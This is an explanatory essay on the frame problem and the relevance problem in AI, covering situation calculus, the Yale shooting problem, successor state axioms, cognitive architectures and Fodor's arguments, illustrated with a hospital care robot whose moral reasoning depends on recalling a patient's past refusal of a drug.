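# The frame problem in cognitive architectures and the limits of moral reasoning in robots

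## What a robot must know before it can reason about right and wrong

In artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind, the frame problem is the difficulty a reasoner has in keeping track of what its actions change. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it in 1969. Their question, the logical frame problem, was how to state in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. Philosophers later extended the name to the relevance problem, the wider question of how a reasoner finds what is relevant to its situation without considering everything it knows.

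The frame problem in its wider sense matters for ethics because moral decisions depend on facts, and a robot can use only the facts it retrieves in time. Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Some think it limits what machines can do in principle, others consider it a difficult engineering problem, and a third group thinks models trained on large amounts of text have largely removed it.

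### Dennett's three robots

The best-known illustration of the frame problem comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery sits on a wagon, so R1 plans a single action, which Dennett writes as PULLOUT (Wagon, Room, t), and gets the wagon out before the explosion. But the bomb is on the same wagon and comes out too. R1 had stored the fact that the bomb was on the wagon, but it never combined that fact with its plan, so it missed a consequence of its own action.

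The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting. R1D1 proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off while it is working on a proof about how many turns the wheels will make. Its conclusions are true, but it could go on deducing them forever, because an action has endless consequences and the rules of deduction don't rank the bomb above the colour of the walls.

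R2D1, the last of the three, has a method for tagging implications as relevant or irrelevant. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb explodes. The method fails because the robot must derive and inspect each implication before tagging it as irrelevant, which is the work the tag was supposed to save. Dennett concluded that an intelligent agent needs a design that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and picks out the useful part without going through the rest.

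Better knowledge of the world would not solve these robots' problem. Dennett imagined an R1D1 that knew the exact probability of every effect it could detect, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon as it moves. This robot has no problem of induction, since it already believes what it should about the future, but it still has to find the one probability that matters before the bomb goes off.

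Dennett required expectations that are reliable but not foolproof, since even people lock their keys in the car and get pianos stuck on staircases. He also insisted that anyone who wants to explain intelligence must address the frame problem, because a person who makes a midnight snack solves some version of it without noticing. Anyone who uses the problem as an argument against machines therefore has to explain why humans, who face it too, mostly cope with it.

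### What a cognitive architecture is

Dennett's robots are sketches, consisting of a planner and whatever the designers add next. Researchers who try to specify a whole mind work on cognitive architectures, which are fixed designs for how perception, memory, reasoning and action fit together in a mind or robot controller. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) reports that most surveys treat such an architecture as a blueprint for intelligence. It puts the number of these designs at around three hundred and examines 84 of them. In ACT-R and Soar, two of the most established architectures, the modules and their connections are fixed across tasks, and learning changes only what the memories hold (*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, 2022).

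*A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts that many of these designs share. Perception delivers a description of the surroundings to working memory, a short-term store that holds the agent's current understanding of its situation and its goals. Long-term memory consists of declarative memory, which contains facts and experiences, and procedural memory, which contains knowledge of what to do under which conditions. On each cycle, procedural memory tests the contents of working memory and selects a single action. That action may change working memory directly, request something from declarative memory, redirect perception or start a movement. The results return to working memory, and the next cycle begins.

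In this scheme the agent reasons only about what is in working memory. Laird and colleagues deliberately prevent other modules from inspecting the long-term stores, accepting that the agent cannot survey everything it knows in exchange for efficient processing. Such an architecture will not fail as R1D1 did, because it never tries to consider everything. But a stored fact cannot affect the agent's reasoning until it is retrieved into working memory, and retrieval requires a cue.

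An imagined example from the same paper illustrates this drawback. A one-armed robot has to put the leftovers from a counter into a refrigerator. It opens the door, stores one item, closes the door, and then opens it again for the next. Its memory of past episodes contains everything it needs to spot the wasted effort, but it examines that memory only after an instructor tells it to improve its performance. The example shows how the robot could learn from the instruction and how much the instruction contributes to that learning.

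A classical architecture stores sentence-like representations and changes them by rules. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguished the classical view by its commitment to a "language of thought", in which representations have parts that combine as words do in a sentence. A robot of this type might store "the patient refused the drug" as a structure with separate parts for the patient, refusing and the drug. It could reuse the parts for refusing and the drug in "the nurse refused the drug", and apply one rule about refusals to both. Usage of "classical" varies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Computational Theory of Mind*, the core thesis behind the label is only that mental activity is Turing-style computation, and some writers add further doctrines, such as the claim that mental representations are built from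 parts. The stronger sense fits Dennett's robots. In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, the philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons call the frame problem a long-standing obstacle to this picture of the mind as rule-governed change of representations, and argue that its lessons extend to the nature of moral norms.

Few current architectures are purely classical. Kotseruba and Tsotsos distinguish symbolic designs, which apply if-then rules to symbols, from emergent ones, which resemble neural networks and spread knowledge over many simple units. Hybrids of the two were the largest group in their sample. Kotseruba and Tsotsos judged symbolic designs strong at planning and reasoning but weaker in changing environments, which include hospital wards and family kitchens.

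Software agents built around language models now belong in the comparison as well. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared ten historical architectures with dozens of recent agent systems and found that the newer systems had adopted much of the older machinery, but unevenly. They also warned against reading too much into labels. A searchable archive and the declarative memory of ACT-R are both called "memory", but only ACT-R's stored items compete for retrieval and fade with time. These details, rather than the labels, matter for the relevance problem. The paper is a preprint, and Fan and Lan do not claim that independent raters would assign the same scores.

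### Four kinds of ethical agent

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor distinguished four senses in which people call machines ethical. The frame problem affects some of these more than others.

An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine, for example, checks that the account has funds, pays out the right sum and often limits daily withdrawals. It is designed to handle transactions honestly, but it contains no representation of honesty.

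An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor had no real machine to cite, so he used fictional examples such as Isaac Asimov's robots, with their three laws, and Robby, the robot in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, who cannot kill a human being even under orders. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts about things. Moor's example was a normal adult human, and he doubted that any machine would become a full ethical agent in the foreseeable future, if ever. Czyszczoń (2025) reassessed the value of Moor's typology for regulators in light of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act.

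Moor wanted researchers to aim at explicit ethical agents, which act from ethics and not merely in accordance with it. Such agents use explicit moral reasoning, which means they reach a decision by representing moral considerations and drawing conclusions from them. A machine does not reason this way if its designers have simply arranged that harmful acts do not occur. However, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, which contains an earlier version of the typology, Moor (2007) allowed that implicit and explicit agents may in some cases differ only in degree.

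Moor's definition requires two abilities, identifying ethical information and processing it. Most discussion of moral machines concerns the processing, such as which principles to install and how to rank them. The relevance problem arises in identifying the information. Moor suggested, as one route, a large script that selects the information relevant to an ethical decision and then processes it, but R2D1 failed at the selection step. Moor called a related difficulty, the lack of common-sense knowledge, probably the most serious objection to robot ethics, though he thought that explicit ethical agents might still do well enough in a limited set of situations, such as distributing aid after a hurricane.

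### The patient and her tablets

A more ordinary case than a bomb on a wagon will make the difficulty easier to follow. A care robot works on a hospital ward, and a nurse tells it to bring a patient her tablets. A month ago the patient refused that drug, and the robot's long-term memory still contains a record of the refusal. It contains many thousands of other facts too, among them these:

- The tablets are in the second drawer of the medicine trolley.
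- The doctor renewed the prescription on Monday.
- The patient has eaten nothing since last night.
- The nurse who gave the order joined the ward last week.
- The patient's daughter visits on Thursdays.
- The floor by the window is wet.
- The robot's battery is at 61 per cent.

To run the errand, the robot needs to know about the drawer, the wet floor and the battery. When it decides whether to hand over the tablets, it must also consider the patient's refusal, at least until someone finds out whether it still stands. The refusal makes other facts relevant too. If the drug made the patient sick on an empty stomach, it matters that she has not eaten. The nurse is new and may never have heard of the refusal, so her order is poor evidence that anyone has considered it. The renewed prescription could mean that the doctor discussed the refusal with the patient, or only that someone renewed the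 whole list at once. Even the daughter's visits, which seem irrelevant, could matter if she was in the room a month ago and knows her mother's reasons.

Withholding the tablets may be wrong, because the patient may have changed her mind weeks ago. But the robot cannot weigh her refusal unless it retrieves the record of it, and a robot like R1 would bring the tablets without retrieving that record from memory.

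The robot could ask her, and often it should. But it would still need a reason to ask about the refusal rather than anything else it has on file, and a robot that checked each order against every record would fail the way R1D1 did. A designer who foresaw the case could make the robot look up past refusals before it delivers any drug. Like the cash machine's balance check, this fixed step would make the robot an implicit ethical agent on this one point. It would not help with the next patient, who has never refused anything but mentioned last night that she has been saving her tablets in a drawer.

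The month's delay also makes memory a problem, because a robot that works with the same people for a long time cannot just accumulate recordings. *Factored Reasoning with Inner Speech and Persistent Memory for Evidence-Grounded Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) recommends a managed memory, with explicit steps for consolidating and updating its contents, and notes that some language-model agents already compress long histories into summaries. A robot that summarized the patient's month would begin selecting what matters weeks before the nurse gives her order, and it might keep the refusal but drop the reason for it.

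### The argument

Gordon Briggs observed in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012) that researchers in machine ethics had mostly assumed the relevant facts were already known. The systems he discussed were given the answers to questions such as whether a soldier was surrendering, and reached a verdict from those answers. Even a robot with a perfect ethical reasoner, he argued, would have to turn its perceptions and background knowledge into cases for the reasoner to judge, and errors at that stage could lead it to act wrongly. For example, flawless principles about respecting refusals would not help a hospital robot that failed to recognize a patient's refusal.

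There is little sign that anyone has closed this gap within cognitive architectures. Hajdas (2025), in a bachelor's thesis at Delft, surveyed nine studies that implement aspects of moral reasoning in such architectures or in frameworks inspired by them. Each study used a different architecture, and all relied on a limited set of pre-programmed behaviours. These small studies give no grounds for trusting such a robot on a real ward, though they do not show that the gap is impossible to close.

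The argument to be tested is that explicit moral reasoning requires the morally relevant facts, and that nobody can rely on any known cognitive architecture to find those facts in an open setting. If both premises hold, nobody can rely on a machine with such an architecture to reason explicitly about right and wrong there.

A setting is open if a robot's designers cannot list in advance the facts that may come to matter. A hospital ward is open in this sense, unlike a chessboard. Relying on a machine means expecting it to find the relevant facts about as dependably as a competent person would, since Dennett's allowance for human error must also apply to robots. The argument does not apply to cash machines and other implicit ethical agents, because their designers have already selected the relevant facts. It also covers only known architectures, so a new design could overturn it. Briggs saw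 no obstacle in principle to a solution, though he thought it might be far off.

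## The logical frame problem and how it was solved

When a care robot carries a patient's tablets to her bed, it must update its record of where they are and leave nearly all its other records unchanged. The logical frame problem is how to state this concisely, and researchers have largely solved it. Their solutions depend on choices that a designer makes before any reasoning starts, and those choices matter a great deal for a moral machine.

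### Situations, actions and fluents

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by proving that a plan will reach its goal. They wrote the proofs in the situation calculus, a way of describing change in first-order logic.

They define a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so the program has only some facts about each situation and derives others from them. A fluent is a property that can change from one situation to the next. Formally, it is a function that takes a situation and returns a value, often true or false. For instance, raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. The expression result(p, σ, s) stands for the situation that results when person p carries out action σ in situation s. An effect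 axiom describes what an action achieves. For example, if a person is standing at a safe with a key that fits it, the safe is open in the situation that results from using the key.

The logician Raymond Reiter later redefined a situation as a finite sequence of actions, a history rather than a snapshot. He insisted on this definition in a 1997 debate in the *Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change*. Under it, a plan is a situation that the program can inspect and reason about. Reiter's notation, do(a, s) for the situation after action a is done in situation s, is now the usual one.

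McCarthy and Hayes encountered the frame problem while formalizing a telephone call in which one person looks up another's number in the phone book and dials it. Their premises included that the caller had a telephone and that the other person was at home, yet they could not prove that the two would talk. The premises did not rule out the caller losing the telephone, or the other person going out, during the lookup. They added a clause about what stays the same during the lookup and admitted that it was ad hoc. They noted that with n actions and m fluents, one might need mn such conditions.

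### Why effect axioms are not enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the difficulty with two effect axioms: painting an object a given colour makes it that colour, and moving an object to a given place puts it there.

Object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but only its position follows from the axioms. The move might have changed A's colour again, because the axioms are also true in a world where things turn green when someone carries them outside.

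The obvious remedy is to add frame axioms, such as "moving an object does not change its colour" and "painting an object does not change its position". Each axiom covers one action and one fluent that the action does not change. Since most actions do not change most fluents, a domain with M actions and N fluents needs nearly M × N frame axioms.

Suppose the care robot has 40 actions and 100 fluents, which makes 4,000 action-fluent pairs. If each action changes three fluents, 120 pairs involve a change and the other 3,880 each need a frame axiom. In their teaching slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) put the total at about twice the number of pairs, or 8,000 here, because a fluent that stays true and a fluent that stays false need separate axioms. Many of these axioms are obvious. For example, an object keeps its colour when someone picks it up or makes a phone call. Others need conditions,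 because dropping an object may well break it but leaves other objects unbroken. Someone has to think of all these facts, and the program then has to reason with them efficiently.

### The law of inertia

People seem to manage with the law of inertia, the single rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Classical logic cannot express this rule because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Suppose a designer writes that moving an object never changes its colour, and later remembers that someone might move an object into a pot of paint. Adding the exception leaves the old conclusion in place and so produces a contradiction. The designer could write the exception into the rule from the start, but there is no end to such exceptions, and the program would have to prove that none applied before it could use the rule.

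Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. In McCarthy's version, circumscription, a predicate called Ab marks abnormal cases, and the law of inertia is a single axiom: a fluent that holds before an action also holds afterwards, unless the case is abnormal. Circumscription adds the assumption that the only abnormal cases are those the other axioms require.

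Logicians define this through models. A model is a complete way things could be that makes all the axioms true. It is minimal if removing any of its abnormal cases, without adding others, would violate the axioms. The program may draw only conclusions that are true in every minimal model. In the painting example, the axioms don't require an exception for colour when someone moves A, so A is still blue when it reaches the garden. McCarthy hoped the method would work just as well for a whole world of blocks that a robot could move and paint.

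### The Yale shooting problem

It did not, and two researchers at Yale found a much simpler case that shows why. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, imagined a person and a gun. Someone loads the gun, waits for a while and then shoots the person. The initial situation is S0, and S1, S2 and S3 are the situations after loading, waiting and shooting. There are four axioms:

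1. The person is alive in S0.
2. The gun is loaded after anyone loads it.
3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, the person is dead afterwards, and the case is abnormal for the fluent "alive".
4. Whatever is true before an event is still true after it, unless the case is abnormal.

Waiting has no effects in these axioms, so the gun should still be loaded in S2 and the person should die. One minimal model gives this result, and we can build it by working forward from S0. The person is alive in S0, and nothing forces an exception during loading, so the person is still alive in S1. The gun is loaded in S1 by the second axiom. Nothing forces an exception during waiting either, so in S2 the person is alive and the gun is loaded. The third axiom then applies, and the person is dead in S3. The only abnormal case in this model is the person ceasing to be alive when the gun is fired.

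The other model comes from working backward from the end. If the shot is assumed to be a normal case for "alive", the person survives it. The third axiom then implies that the gun was not loaded in S2. But it was loaded in S1, because someone had just loaded it, so by the fourth axiom the waiting must have been an abnormal case for "loaded". In this model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait for no stated reason, and the person is alive in S3. This model also contains exactly one abnormal case.

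Every model must contain at least one abnormal case, because the third axiom applies if the person stays alive and the gun stays loaded until S2. The two models have different abnormal cases, and neither includes the other's, so both are minimal. The program may conclude only what is true in both models: the person is alive up to S2, the gun is loaded in S1, and the person is either alive or dead in S3.

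Circumscription compares sets of exceptions without regard to time. Hanks and McDermott thought the logic should instead prefer models in which exceptions happen as late as possible, a criterion they credited to Yoav Shoham. Shoham had a logic that did this, and Vladimir Lifschitz had a new form of circumscription that could. Hanks and McDermott were not much impressed by Lifschitz's repair because, they argued, someone first had to work out the right criterion on other grounds, and the elaborate new axiom only recorded it. They also obtained the unwanted result in two other non-monotonic logics, including Reiter's default logic, and concluded that such logics could not represent this kind of reasoning.

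That conclusion was too strong, at least for default logic. In *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* (2015), Lifschitz pointed out that Hanks and McDermott had carried McCarthy's abnormality predicate over into default logic and had never tested the rule that Reiter proposed in 1980. Under Reiter's rule, if a fluent holds before an action and it is consistent to assume that it still holds afterwards, the program concludes that it does. Nobody had tried this "frame default" on a specific domain by 1987, the year researchers noticed that rules in the programming language Prolog behave much like Reiter's defaults. They later built fast programs, called answer set solvers, to compute the consequences of such rules.

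Logic programming also deals with the Yale shooting problem, because it represents the effect of an action as a one-way rule instead of an implication. The program can infer a death from a loaded gun and a shot, but it cannot infer from survival that the gun was empty. The unwanted model depends on that backward inference, so without it the program concludes that the gun stays loaded and the person dies.

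### Successor state axioms

Reiter published a different solution in 1991 that needs no non-monotonic logic. Part of the idea came from Andrew Haas, who had suggested stating which actions could explain a given change. Lenhart Schubert gives an example in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* (1990): if a robot was holding an object and no longer holds it after action a, then a was the action of putting it down. It follows that the robot still holds the object after any other action, so no separate statement is needed for each one.

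Reiter turned such explanations into a standard form, the successor state axiom, with one axiom for each fluent F:

F holds after action a if and only if a makes F true, or F held before and a does not make it false.

For the fluent "the robot is holding x", the care robot's axiom might be:

Holding(x, do(a, s)) ↔ a = PickUp(x) ∨ [Holding(x, s) ∧ a ≠ PutDown(x) ∧ a ≠ HandOver(x)]

Suppose the robot picks up the tablets and drives to the bed. The first condition fails because driving is not picking up. But the robot held the tablets before it set off, and driving is neither putting them down nor handing them over, so it still holds them when it arrives. The same axiom also implies that the robot no longer holds the tablets after handing them over, and that if it was not holding a cup when it left the trolley, it is not holding one when it reaches the bed.

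The axiom also lets the program check a plan by working backward, a method called regression. To find out whether a fluent holds after ten actions, the program replaces the question with an equivalent one about the situation after nine, and repeats this step until the question is only about the initial situation. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) uses regression to prove that a switch is up after two flips if and only if it was up at the start.

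For the robot with 40 actions and 100 fluents, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Statements needed to cover what stays the same |
|---|---|
| Frame axioms, one for each unaffected pair | 3,880 |
| Frame axioms, with staying true and staying false separate | About 8,000 |
| Law of inertia as a default | 1 general rule |
| Successor state axioms | 100, which also describe the effects |

With the first three methods, the designer still has to write effect axioms for the 120 changes. With Reiter's approach, the designer has to add 40 axioms, one for each action, stating when it is possible. The program also needs 780 statements specifying that different action names stand for different actions, though a computer can generate these from the list of names.

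The saving depends on most fluents being affected by only a few actions. With 120 changes spread over 100 fluents, each axiom mentions 1.2 actions on average. *Situation Calculus by Term Rewriting* (2020) warns that an axiom becomes very long if thousands or millions of actions affect the same fluent.

A more serious condition is completeness. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) notes that successor state axioms implicitly assume that a fluent can change only in the ways they list. If a nurse takes the tablets out of the robot's gripper, the Holding axiom implies that the robot still has them, because taking is not on the list. The designer can add it, but has to think of it first, and people on a hospital ward can interfere with a robot in many ways.

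Using the axioms also takes computation. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, credited successor state axioms with solving the representational frame problem, which concerns how much a designer has to write down. He distinguished it from the inferential frame problem, which concerns how much work the program does to carry unchanged facts forward. The robot must go through all fifty actions of an errand to establish by regression that the floor by the window is still wet, although none of them touched the floor. Thielscher's fluent calculus instead treats a state as a collection of facts. An action's axiom specifies which facts to remove and which to add, and the rest carry over together.

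### Indirect effects and unforeseen obstacles

Two related problems remained after researchers had dealt with the frame problem. The ramification problem concerns indirect effects. When the robot moves a tray, the tablets and spoon on it move too. Dennett's R1 failed on a ramification, since moving the wagon out of the room also moved the bomb that was on it.

A natural way to handle the tray is to add a general constraint, such as that anything on a tray is wherever the tray is. But *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* points out that Reiter's simple solution assumes there are no such constraints. The designer can instead work out the indirect effects by hand, so that the axiom for the tablets' location includes the case in which the robot moves something they are resting on. This is manageable for a tray but much harder for a machine with hundreds of connected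 parts.

The frame default works better here. Lifschitz describes the RCS Advisor, a logic program that engineers used to check whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in orbit when several parts of its control system were not working. The program encoded only the direct effect of flipping a switch, a change in the switch's position. The indirect effects followed from general rules about the system. Lifschitz thought it would not have been straightforward to do the same with the kind of explanatory axioms that Haas and Schubert proposed.

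The qualification problem concerns the conditions under which an action works. McCarthy and Hayes were already aware of it in 1969. In their example, a telephone call could fail because the page with the number was missing, the number had been inked out or the phone system was down, and they could always add more obstacles. They suggested that the program conclude that the call will probably succeed unless its stored information indicates otherwise, but warned that the idea was tentative and might prove useless.

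Later default logics made this kind of reasoning precise. A robot can assume it can hand over the tablets without first proving that its gripper has not jammed and that the patient is not asleep. It drops the assumption only if it has information about an obstacle and a rule that connects the obstacle to the action. Nobody has to rule out every obstacle in advance, but the robot will not notice an obstacle that the designer never described.

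Several researchers have claimed to solve the whole family of problems. The foreword to a book by Thielscher credits him with a convincing solution to both ramification and qualification, though forewords tend to favor the books they introduce. The philosopher John Pollock proposed his own solutions in OSCAR, his architecture for defeasible reasoning.

### How far the problem is solved

Murray Shanahan, who wrote *Solving the Frame Problem* (1997) and later the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, judges that the technical problem is "more-or-less solved". He considers several existing solutions adequate for logic-based AI, though he grants that a full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, actions with uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects, and that improvements continue to appear. Lifschitz makes a narrower claim, defending one particular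 method, the frame default. He writes that by 2001 it had been "fully exonerated" and had been used successfully in an important application.

This assessment seems fair, because the leading methods now handle the shooting scenario and a designer can describe a robot's actions without thousands of frame axioms. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* recounts how researchers also extended Reiter's solution to cover what an agent knows. A robot can therefore reason about the difference between a patient who has not refused a drug and one whose wishes it does not know.

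All of these methods start from a list of fluents that a designer has already chosen. Fodor challenged the law of inertia itself on related grounds, arguing that whether most things stay the same depends on which properties one counts. Suppose the care robot's 100 fluents cover the positions of objects, the contents of drawers, current prescriptions, wet floors and the state of its battery. With 100 correct axioms, it can prove that after the handover the patient has her tablets and the floor by the window is still wet. If "the patient has consented" is not among the fluents, the robot can prove neither that she has consented nor that she has not, and it has no means of raising the question. Nothing in the logic reveals the omission, because every conclusion the robot draws about its 100 fluents may be correct.

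The designer can of course add the missing fluent, where p is a patient and d a drug:

Consented(p, d, do(a, s)) ↔ a = Agree(p, d) ∨ [Consented(p, d, s) ∧ a ≠ Refuse(p, d)]

The patient's refusal a month ago makes this fluent false, and it stays false until she agrees. That may be the cautious answer, but the robot reaches it the same way it concludes that a cup is still on a shelf. Hanks and McDermott noticed a similar limit in their own example. If several years had passed between the waiting and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. The designer could add a change of mind to the list of actions, but patients do not always announce one. The new axiom also covers only consent. For the patient who is saving her tablets in a drawer, the robot needs another fluent, and someone has to think of it before she starts.

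## The relevance problem

Suppose the care robot's designers have given it fluents for consent, for tablets hidden in drawers and for everything else a patient might do, so that it now holds ten thousand facts about the ward. Successor state axioms let it update these facts correctly after each action, but they do not determine which facts it should consider when a nurse asks it to fetch some tablets.

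### Updating, economy and relevance

Writers on the frame problem often confuse three questions that need different answers. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, distinguished six versions of the problem in all and argued that a popular answer to one does not solve another.

After acting, a reasoner has to work out which of its beliefs to update. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The robot should update its belief about the cup's location but not its belief about the room's temperature. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too, and the robot will miss this unless it considers the spoon. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that the problem has little to do with action, because a reasoner has to fit any new event into what it already believes, even one it didn't cause.

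The robot also has to update its beliefs quickly. If it had as many beliefs as a person, it could not check its whole database after every movement and finish in time. Most symbolic programs avoid this with what Drew McDermott, who helped to discover the Yale shooting problem, called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program changes the entries that the action directly concerns and ignores the rest. After taking out the cup, the robot rewrites its entries for the cup and the cupboard but not for the spoon. This is fast, but it leaves entries out of date when an action has side effects, such as moving a spoon that was in the cup.

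A reasoner still needs a way to tell what is relevant. The sleeping dog strategy relies on a programmer's list of what each action affects. Nobody can draw up such a list for a decision like whether to hand over the tablets, because what is relevant depends on what else the reasoner believes. In Chow's example, the result of tonight's football game would otherwise seem irrelevant to whether there is beer in your friend's fridge, but it matters if you know that his favourite team was playing and that he drinks too much whenever it wins.

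The robot cannot solve this problem by testing each of its facts for relevance. If each test takes a millisecond, testing ten thousand facts takes ten seconds, which a patient might tolerate. But the fact that she has not eaten may matter only in combination with the fact that the drug once made her sick, so the robot would also have to test combinations. Testing the pairs, of which there are about 50 million, would take nearly 14 hours, and testing the roughly 167 billion sets of three would take more than five years.

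In *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance*, the philosopher Richard Samuels (2010) defended classical computation against the whole family of relevance problems. He argued that some arise only if one credits people with implausible powers, and others only if one misdescribes classical computation. He considered the rest hard research questions for any theory of the mind and so, unlike Fodor, saw in them no special reason to reject the classical one.

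### Fodor's argument

Fodor started from a contrast between perception and thought, which he illustrated with a blink in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985). If an old friend jabs a finger at your eye, you blink, however certain you are that he would never hurt you, because the reflex has no access to that belief. Much of perception works in a similar way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you have measured them. Fodor called such systems informationally encapsulated, meaning they can use only the information in their own limited store. An encapsulated system hardly has a relevance problem, since it has so little to search.

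Thinking is different, in Fodor's view. He held that belief fixation, the process by which a person comes to accept some beliefs and reject others, can draw on anything the person knows. His argument that classical computation cannot explain it has three premises:

1. Belief fixation is isotropic. Any piece of knowledge could turn out to be relevant to any other.
2. Belief fixation is Quinean. How well a belief is supported depends on properties of the whole belief system.
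3. Classical computation responds only to local properties of representations, which means the form of the symbols it is working on.

The football game and the beer are an example of isotropy. The second premise is named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that we test beliefs against evidence together rather than one at a time. Suppose some tablets are missing from the medicine trolley. If no others are missing in the hospital, the simplest explanation may be that a patient took them. If the counts are also wrong on three other wards, an error in the pharmacy's records is a simpler explanation. The simplicity of "a patient took them" therefore depends on what else one believes, which is why Fodor called simplicity a global property. Another global property he described was conservatism, or how few of one's existing beliefs a new belief would overturn.

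The third premise describes what many people find attractive about classical computation. A program can apply the rule "from P and if P then Q, infer Q" by checking the form of two sentences. Samuels explains in *Classical Computational Models* that this lets a machine make sensible inferences without an inner interpreter that understands the sentences. But the form of a sentence does not show how well it would fit with everything else the machine has stored.

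The argument also depends on the fact that people form beliefs quickly and mostly well, since otherwise a theory would have no success to explain. Fodor's evidence for this was that people survive. Because he considered the computational theory the only plausible theory of mind, he became pessimistic about a science of thought rather than concluding that thinking is supernatural. Fodor (1983) wrote in *The Modularity of Mind* that such a science had made "approximately no progress", and suggested that the lack of encapsulation might be the reason.

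### How well the premises hold up

It is hard to deny that any belief could be relevant to any other. Chow notes that even an itch on your left hand can bear on whether you will get a promotion, if you hold the right superstition. But a reasoner doesn't necessarily consider every belief that could be relevant. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, accused Fodor of assuming that people use all the relevant evidence they have. They imagined someone choosing a dish for his grandmother, who is coming to dinner. He decides on osso bucco because she likes Italian food, praises a restaurant that specializes in it, and complains that he always serves her kedgeree. He has forgotten her remark that one can't find good veal any more. His choice is still reasonable, even though he ignored relevant evidence stored in his memory. Sperber and Wilson added that if rationality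 did require using all the available evidence, it would be arbitrary to stop at one's own memory and not search the libraries too.

The second premise is plausible as an account of how well evidence supports a scientific theory. Fodor thought everyday thinking resembles scientific discovery on a small scale. The comparison does not help him much, because scientific discovery takes many people a long time, and they still get things wrong. The motions of objects on Earth were always relevant to the motions of the planets, but people did not know this until Newton. A person deciding what to cook does not do comparable work in half a minute. Chow doubts that anyone except Fodor believes ordinary thinking is global in this sense. In an earlier paper that Chow quotes, Samuels suggested that people may fail to judge simplicity in exactly those cases where they would have to consult too many beliefs,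 as a classical theory would predict. He offered this only as a possibility that the evidence does not rule out, but Fodor's argument requires it to be false.

The third premise is true on a narrow reading, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Whether a patient's name comes first in an alphabetical list depends on every other name in the list. But a program can find the first name by comparing two names at a time, using only the letters in those two names. Local steps can therefore establish a property that depends on a whole set, although the work grows with the size of the set. Fodor wrote that consulting all of one's beliefs is the "only guaranteed way" to compute a global property classically, so his objection is about the amount of computation required. Samuels replied that a guarantee is irrelevant, since people have none either.

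Scholars also dispute which theory Fodor was attacking. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), who named this part of his case the Globality Problem, explain that it targets a version of the computational theory in which only the essential, non-relational properties of a representation affect thinking. Fodor recognized a weaker version that lets relations between representations count, but considered it incompatible with a classical Turing architecture. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, keeps its memory on a tape without addresses. Samuels points out that classical models of the mind almost always assume memory with addresses, and may also run several processes at once or include chance. Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, protested that he had claimed only that the mind is a computational system, not that it has the architecture of a Turing machine.

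These replies weaken the claim that classical computation could never explain belief fixation. They help the care robot much less, because a program can use an address to jump straight to the record of the patient's refusal only if something has already supplied the right address. Susan Schneider's *Yes, it does* (2007) treats the worries about global properties and relevance as separate problems, and the worry about relevance is harder to answer.

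### Dreyfus's regress of contexts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a "regress of contexts" undermines the most natural way to tell a machine what is relevant, which is to store a list of what matters in each kind of context. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea should notice that it can now fill the cup. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it should notice the patch of shelf that the cup was covering. So the robot needs to know which context it is in, and it can recognize a context only by its features. It has to select those features from countless others and interpret them, and both steps depend on a broader context, which it must recognize in the same way.

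Suppose two nurses run past the care robot. They may be responding to an emergency, in which case the robot should drop its errand and clear the corridor, or they may be late for a meeting. An alarm in the next room would suggest an emergency, unless the engineers are testing the alarms today. The robot may have a message about the test in its memory, but it will look for the message only if it already suspects that the alarm might not signal an emergency.

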